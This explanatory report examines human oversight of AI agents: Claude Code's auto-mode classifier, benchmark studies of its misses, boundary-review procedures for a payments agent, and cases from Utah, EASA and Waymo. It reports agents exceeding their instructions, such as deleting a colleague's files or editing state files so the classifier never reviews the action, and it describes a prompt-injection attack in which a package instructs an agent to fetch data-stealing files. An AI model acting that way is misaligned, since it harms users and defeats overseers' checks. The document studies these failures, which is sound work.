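| Tester, early in a session | 17% | −11 cents |
| Tester, after 50 prompts | 5% | −23 cents |
| Auto mode, clearly dangerous commands | 89% | +88 cents |
| Auto mode, the 52 real cases from March | 83% | +82 cents |

Whether the click is worth anything depends on the size of the loss it could prevent. If the average loss were $10,000, the average tester's review would be worth about $1.08 per command and auto mode about $8.89. Auto mode is worth more at any level of loss because it catches more, blocks less good work and costs less.

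Suppose instead that a developer carefully reads each command that auto mode allows, spending 40 seconds, worth $1, on each and catching 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. At an average loss of $1,000, this prevents about 9 cents of loss per command, which doesn't justify the time. The review breaks even when the average loss is about $11,000. If a dangerous command would destroy a production database worth $1 million, the review prevents $88 of loss for $1. This supports Anthropic's announcement, which still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

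### How far the evidence supports the change

Anthropic gains if customers hand more work to Claude. It reports that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), though the most productive teams may have adopted auto mode first. It also commissioned the tester study and chose what to publish. These are reasons to want independent replication, but Anthropic has published unflattering figures too, including the 17 per cent miss rate in March.

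The testers had less to lose than real users because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a dangerous command didn't threaten their own code. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. A developer protecting a real project would probably do better than 13.6 per cent, but would have to do more than six times better to match the classifier.

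The comparison of real sessions is weaker because its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions, and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions because those ran longer. Anthropic's percentages would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, reversing the result. Users also chose their own mode at the time. If cautious developers kept manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions would contain more harm even if approval were the better check.

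The standard of comparison was also low. Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a reasonable test for a default, which mostly affects average users, but in March Anthropic had written that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Under the new default, people who had no checks gain one if they accept the change, but careful users lose their review of each action unless they switch back. Users who had set their own default kept it, though Claude Code might offer them the change once, so some people who had no checks will still have none.

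Anthropic's announcement also leaves out a promising alternative, which is to keep asking people but much less often. In the February study, only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through Anthropic's API appeared to be irreversible. An agent that stopped only for those would ask about once in every 125 actions. People might read these rare prompts more carefully, and the classifier could handle the other actions.

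The developer Simon Willison accepted the argument about fatigue but was not fully reassured. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. He asked for more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions, and described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a software package tells the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. The command looks like ordinary preparation, so a person would probably approve it too. Willison's response is to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which limits the damage whether a person or auto mode reviews the command.

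### When the request is ambiguous

The most serious challenge to auto mode comes from requests that don't specify exactly what the agent may touch. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the March version with 128 requests to delete code branches or old files, cancel computing jobs or restart services. Each request had a clear purpose but an unclear scope or risk. Auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of the unauthorised actions (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4).

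Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8 per cent were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When agents couldn't find the usual command for clearing out old files, they often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. On that task, auto mode missed 92.9 per cent of unauthorised actions. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed, missing 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocking 31.9 per cent of the others. According to Machine Heart's summary of the test, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a language model decided which actions were authorised and people checked its labels.

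Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer software. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54 per cent) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37 per cent). Among rival products, Codex's check approved 93 per cent of its agent's unauthorised actions and Qwen Code's approved 80 per cent. Twenty-four actions are too few to show that Claude Code had improved since the spring, especially as resubmitting the same 24 led to 10 approvals on one occasion and 16 on another.

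Yang and colleagues also found why the checks failed. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. A more capable classifier can't apply a rule it hasn't been given, and stronger models didn't reliably help.

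Claude Code made far fewer errors when requests stated what was permitted. Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions after adding a sentence to each request that named the permitted environment, owner and part of the software. Misses fell from 67 to 8 per cent, and wrong blocks fell from 42 to 2 per cent.

| Test of auto mode | What it had to stop | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
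| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests | 81%, or 70% of those the classifier reviewed |
| Yang and colleagues, November | 24 unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, same 24 actions resubmitted | The same, with the permitted scope stated | 8% |

These rates differ mainly because the tests require different judgements. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous whoever asked for it, but deleting a folder may be fine or disastrous depending on whose it is. Anthropic found the same weakness in March. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. Ji and colleagues likewise attribute the gap between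 their figure and Anthropic's to the different workload and don't consider the two contradictory. They deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so their 81 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

The ambiguous cases also weaken the comparison with people. The user who asked for the clean-up probably knows that a colleague's files are off limits, but the classifier lacks that information. Asking the user could help most in these cases, but the August experiment tested people only on commands that anyone could see were dangerous, and neither benchmark included people. Users might still click "approve" out of habit, but a direct question, such as whether to delete a colleague's files too, would give them a better chance to use what they know.

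### From Claude Code to other applications

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. It was already the default in Claude Science, the company's application for researchers, according to an October release note from Anthropic (2026). When Claude works in a web browser, it still asks before downloading a file or entering sensitive information into a page, according to Anthropic's support guide. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start Claude Code in manual mode.

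Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the data it published in August cover only Claude Code and may not apply to the others. In February, Anthropic warned that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, compare versions and review changes before release. A mistaken code edit usually leaves the old version intact, whereas nobody can recall a mistaken email once a customer has read it. The classifier may also have to handle more ambiguity outside coding, where an agent asked to "tell everyone about the new date" has to decide who "everyone" is.

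### Approving plans and writing rules

Defenders of auto mode can argue that Anthropic moved human oversight to an earlier stage, where people are better at it. A user can ask Claude for a plan, correct it, and then make one choice that both approves the plan and lets auto mode supervise the work. This replaces perhaps a hundred small decisions with one that the user has a reason to think about. Users can also write rules in advance, including "ask" rules that bring back the prompt for particular actions, such as sending code to a shared project.

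Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that this can work. When they reran all 128 tasks with the permitted scope stated, Claude Code proposed no unauthorised actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came before the check, because the agent had been told its limits and kept to them. By the rule of three, 128 tasks without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. Yang and colleagues also took their rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete, whereas a real user may leave out an important one.

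Permission rules also have gaps. Anthropic warns that an "ask" rule for the usual push command won't match if Claude writes the same command in a different form. A developer's personal exception can override some of the organisation's restrictions, unless administrators set those restrictions as firm denials. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier will treat that as a reason to block, but the instruction may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

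It is less certain that people oversee plans well. The 39 per cent rejection rate shows that they engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe ones. A user may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong database, then approve a plan to "remove old experiment files" without noticing that it doesn't specify whose files. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, though these are one of the main ways an agent could discover an unstated limit. Six months earlier, Anthropic had called such questions an important kind of oversight.

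Whether oversight moved or disappeared therefore depends on the user. Users who read plans and write rules have replaced a weak check with a probably better one. But a user who types a vague request and accepts the defaults has stopped reviewing most individual actions without reviewing anything else instead. That user may have lost little, since people who click through prompts catch few dangerous commands, but now relies on a classifier that does worst on vague requests. To test the stronger claim that people now oversee the work at an earlier stage, Anthropic could repeat its experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

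## How a boundary is reviewed, moved and moved back

Anthropic changed Claude Code's default after one large study. An organisation that runs an agent for years has to make such decisions repeatedly, and sometimes has to restore a check it removed. A regular cycle helps because people can follow it even when nothing seems wrong:

1. The owner of the boundary records the rule, the reason for it, and the conditions for loosening and tightening it.
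2. Staff collect evidence about the agent, including how many actions of that class it took, how many went wrong and how long each mistake took to discover.
3. Somebody outside the review team tests the reviewers with seeded errors.
4. The owner compares the results with the recorded conditions and decides whether to loosen, keep or tighten the boundary.
5. If the owner loosens it, the change starts with a small share of the work.
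6. Staff watch that share for a period they chose beforehand.
7. If a tightening condition occurs, the owner restores the check immediately and investigates afterwards.

The recorded reason matters most when the owner changes. A new finance director who reads only "a clerk approves invoices above $1,000" can't tell whether the rule exists to catch forgeries, to satisfy an auditor, or to correct for an early version of the agent that misread decimal points. A better model might remove the last reason, but it wouldn't change what the auditor requires.

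Starting small limits the loss from a wrong decision. Suppose 200 of the company's 500 daily payments are between $1,000 and $5,000, and the director wants the agent to make them without approval. The company could begin with a random tenth of them, about 420 a month. If the agent sent 5 per cent of these to the wrong account, the company would lose at most about $105,000 that month, compared with more than $1 million if the agent handled them all. Clerks would still check the other nine-tenths, so the company could compare the two groups. But 420 payments are too few to rule out rare mistakes. Bengio and colleagues recommend a similar gradual rollout, modelled on clinical trials, for studying how AI affects mental health.

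### What should trigger a review

The company should set a date for each review, because workload, staffing and reliability usually change too gradually to prompt one. It should hold the review sooner if the developer changes the model, the agent takes on a wider task, something goes wrong, or the clerks catch fewer of the errors planted to test them.

These events call for different responses. Before a new model handles real payments, the company can run a standard set of test cases on it, and repeat the full trial only if the results differ from the old model's. If the agent starts paying foreign invoices, the company can require a clerk's approval for each one and leave the rule for domestic invoices unchanged. If the catch rate falls, the problem is with the review, so the company should first look at the clerks' workload and training. Until it has fixed the problem, it should not treat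 their approvals as evidence that the agent is reliable.

The rule for restoring the check needs a threshold for the number of incidents. If a single wrong payment restored it, even a very good agent would regularly lose its autonomy. An agent that makes one mistake in every 20,000 payments, for example, makes one about every 40 working days. Suppose the company instead restores the check after three wrong payments in a month. If mistakes are independent and the company finds them all, this agent would trigger the rule by chance in fewer than 2 per cent of months. An agent ten times worse would trigger it in about 90 per cent of months. A single payment to a forger should still restore the check, because the forger may try the same trick the next day.

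### Testing the reviewers with seeded errors

An internal auditor could measure the clerks' catch rate by adding 100 false payments, such as invoices with altered account numbers, to their queue at random times over a quarter. The payments system would recognise each one by a hidden reference and block it if a clerk approved it.

If the clerks stop 20 of the 100, the measured catch rate is 20 per cent, but they may have been lucky or unlucky. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

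(x + z²/2n ± z·√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here x is the measured rate, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent range.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Measured catch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

Even a wide range for the clerks' catch rate can be enough for a decision. With the better agent, which gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, the clerks' check costs $7 per payment. The check pays for itself at a catch rate above 70 per cent if a wrong payment loses $10,000, and above 7 per cent if it loses $100,000. With an estimated catch rate of 13 to 29 per cent, the company should keep the check on the larger payments, and either improve it or drop it on the smaller ones.

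Small changes in the catch rate are harder to detect. With 100 seeded errors a quarter, the company has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 40 per cent. It would need nearly 400 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent.

If each false payment takes half an hour to make, at $40 an hour, and $5 to review, it costs $25. A hundred of them cost $2,500, which is cheap for a company with large payments. If the company handles 30,000 payments a quarter and loses $100,000 on each wrong one, every percentage point of catch rate is worth about $30,000.

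Seeding also has drawbacks that are harder to quantify. A careful clerk may phone a real supplier about a fake invoice, so the auditor needs to provide a stand-in number. Clerks may feel that the company is trying to trap them. It helps to tell them that tests happen, though not when, and to use the results to judge the check rather than to discipline individuals. A clerk who assumes that every odd invoice is a test might also treat a real forgery casually, so every stopped payment should go through the same procedure.

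The clerks would otherwise see only about 30 wrong payments a quarter, so adding 100 seeded ones more than quadruples the number in their queue. The extra errors may make the clerks more alert, as extra targets did for the students in the probe-trial experiments. If the company then stopped seeding, the catch rate could fall below the last rate it measured.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

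Utah is testing whether doctors can gradually step back from renewing prescriptions. Under a state programme that temporarily relaxes rules for AI companies, Doctronic's AI system asks patients about a medicine they already take and decides whether to renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start new prescriptions or renew controlled substances. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. They then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

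Fortune (2026) described a stricter rule that has doctors check the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The contract's drug list has at least nine categories, so that rule would require at least 2,250 reviews. The trial covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. The list includes both antacids and blood thinners, and a good record on antacids would not show that the AI can safely renew blood thinners.

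The contract also bases the phases on the number of patients, not on results. It lists measurements for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. In the last phase, doctors' review of a sample could easily miss rare mistakes. If the AI handled 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was harmful, a 5 per cent sample would include a harmful one about every two months. Doctors would see it only after the pharmacy had received it.

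About seven months into the partnership, a doctor still had to approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97 per cent of the time. The higher figure is biased in the AI's favour, because the second doctor could approve renewals the first had doubted but didn't re-examine those the first had approved.

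Clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, according to slides the state prepared for its medical board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*). This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous renewal. Deliberately inserting errors for them to catch could test that. The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic. The law professor Michelle Mello was concerned that no independent evaluation was planned (Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). The state has since started one.

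The AI referred the other 28 per cent of cases to doctors, who considered 31 per cent of those referrals too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company can tune the system to approve more. If it does, the earlier results will be from a different system. The extra approvals will also be borderline cases, for which the AI's record of recommended renewals is least informative.

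On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused the next day because a doctor still reviewed every decision. That was a good reason to continue the first phase, but it would no longer apply once doctors began reviewing renewals after the fact. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The state has since formed a working group with the medical board and lists several clinicians on a healthcare AI advisory group.

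The state tightened the trial by removing one drug from the list and strengthening the requirements on health records, after the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the AI should need access to a patient's record. At about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found ways to manipulate the system. There was also no robust evidence yet that patients benefited (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

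Under the contract, the trial is easy to reverse, because the state or Doctronic can end it at any time for any reason. The contract was due to expire in October 2026 unless the state granted its single extension of up to a year. As long as doctors still approve every prescription renewal, they could carry on without the AI. But if clinics came to rely on the system and stopped handling renewals themselves, ending the trial would leave patients looking for a doctor in a state where most counties are short of them.

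Utah is already expanding the programme. In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*), and these have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The state also expects companies to tell the public which phase a pilot is in and when that phase changed (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Regulatory Relief Process*). Other regulators could ask for the same disclosure, which lets outsiders compare each change with the evidence available at the time.

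### One pilot at the controls

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considered removing a human check but left it in place. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed keeping two pilots at the controls for takeoff and landing but letting one rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. EASA's 2025 study concluded that nobody had sufficiently shown this to be as safe as keeping both pilots at the controls throughout. The lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, and a colleague woken in an emergency might be too groggy to help. The pilots would also be unable to catch each other's mistakes while one was resting.

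This conclusion doesn't mean the arrangement is less safe. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the second pilot, which is sensible when a failure could kill hundreds of people. Trial flights alone could hardly meet that burden. If a fatal accident happened once in 5 million flights, it would take about 15 million flights without one to show that the new arrangement was no worse. Manufacturers would have to rely mainly on simulators, medical research and better cockpit technology.

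The decision would also be slow to reverse once airlines had adapted to it. They would hire and train fewer pilots, and manufacturers might design cockpits around one person. These aircraft would fly for decades, and airlines would need years to train enough pilots to put a second one back in each cockpit. Waiting has a drawback too, because airlines give up savings they might have been able to make safely. But EASA can approve the change later if the evidence improves.

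### Waymo on California's freeways

California allowed Waymo to run driverless cars on freeways, then withdrew permission. Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported that month that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these incidents. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

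The state reasonably acted before there was a crash. Waymo's strong safety record came from city streets, and a car that ignores a road closure at freeway speed could kill a construction worker. A few incidents can't show how often the cars would make such mistakes, but they can justify a pause while someone investigates.

Reversing the permission was easy because the state could separate freeways from the rest of the service. On 18 November Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Some trips took longer, but passengers could reach their destinations, and other people could still drive on the freeway. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

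| | Utah prescription renewals | One pilot during the cruise | Waymo on freeways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A state AI office and the licensing division, over the medical board's later objection | The aviation regulator | The state, followed by the company |
| Main evidence | Doctors' agreement with the AI | A study of the risks, before any change | Incidents without reported injuries |
| Result | Doctors still approved every renewal about seven months in | Two pilots remain at the controls | The state withdrew permission after about a year |
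| How easily the step could be reversed | Easily while doctors still do the work | Slowly, once airlines had fewer pilots | Within a day, with city service continuing |

In all three cases, a public body had the legal power to keep or restore the human role, but the cases differed in how much of a fallback would remain. California could act quickly because the alternative was already operating. EASA had more reason to decide cautiously because its fallback would have shrunk with every year that airlines used one pilot.

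### Why a check is harder to restore than to remove

A company can remove a check in an afternoon by changing a setting. To restore it, the company needs people with the time and skill to do the work, and they may have left or fallen out of practice. Suppose the payments company now makes 2,000 payments each working day with no clerks, and a faulty update sends 1 per cent of them to the wrong account, at $1,000 each. It loses $20,000 a day. If hiring and training new clerks takes 20 weeks, the company either loses $2 million in the meantime or stops the agent and leaves its suppliers unpaid. Returning to the previous model would be much cheaper, but that works only if the developer still offers it and it doesn't have the same fault.

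Retaining a few trained people shortens the gap. Two clerks can review 240 payments a day. If they check the largest payments, which make up 60 per cent of the potential losses, and catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones, they save $7,200 a day, or $720,000 over the 20 weeks. If each clerk stays in practice by processing invoices by hand one day a week and does other work on the other four, the practice days cost $24,000 a year in total, at a salary of $60,000 each. This pays for itself if the company expects to need the clerks at least once in 30 years.

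The company wouldn't need such a reserve for drafting payments, because anyone can fix a bad draft. It should spend the money where a long interruption would do serious damage. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise their own fatigue, and helping them keep their skills in the work they oversee.

Rehearsals show whether the fallback works. Once a quarter, the company could switch the agent off for a day and have the clerks take over. They might discover that a bank password has expired or that only the agent's records contain the suppliers' current telephone numbers. With two clerks, most of that day's payments would have to wait, so managers will want to rehearse on a quiet day, though that is a poor test of an emergency. People working by hand will also make some mistakes.

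Expiry dates help when nobody gets round to reviewing a permission. If the agent's authority ends on 30 June unless the director renews it, the check returns by default. Utah's contract uses this method. The drawback is regular paperwork, and a busy director may renew the permission without reading the evidence. An expiry date also has little force unless the company keeps trained clerks, because without them the director has to renew the permission to keep paying suppliers.

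### A boundary record for the payments agent

The record below covers one class of action and uses invented figures. It fits on a page, so a new director or an auditor can read it in a few minutes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Paying an invoice that matches an order |
| Boundary | The agent may pay up to $1,000 alone if the supplier's bank details have not changed for 90 days, up to $20,000 a day in total. A clerk approves all other payments. |
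| Enforcement | Limits at the bank that the agent cannot change |
| Reason | The agent may pay a forged or mistaken invoice |
| Type | Conditional |
| Owner | Finance director; the chief accountant may tighten the boundary in the director's absence |
| Evidence about the agent | Wrong payments that clerks stop or the monthly reconciliation finds |
| Evidence about the clerks | 100 seeded errors a quarter, including forged invoices, duplicates and altered account numbers |
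| Loosening condition | The limit may rise to $5,000 if 2,000 reviewed payments between $1,000 and $5,000 include none to a wrong account, and clerks caught at least half of the latest seeded errors |
| First step if loosened | A random tenth of eligible payments for one month, with a separate limit of $50,000 a day |
| Tightening condition | The limit falls to zero the same day if the agent pays a forged invoice, makes three wrong payments in a month, or gets a new model. It stays there until the director approves a new test. |
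| If clerks catch fewer than 40 of 100 seeded errors | No loosening; the director reviews workload and training within a week |
| Fallback | Two trained clerks process invoices by hand one day a week; the company rehearses a day without the agent each quarter |
| Next review | 31 March 2027, or sooner after an incident, a new model, a wider task or a fall in the catch rate |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027; the limit then falls to zero unless the director renews it in writing |
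| Related fixed boundary | Someone telephones the supplier before any change of bank details, whatever the agent's record |
| Change log | Date, decision, evidence and the name of the person who decided |
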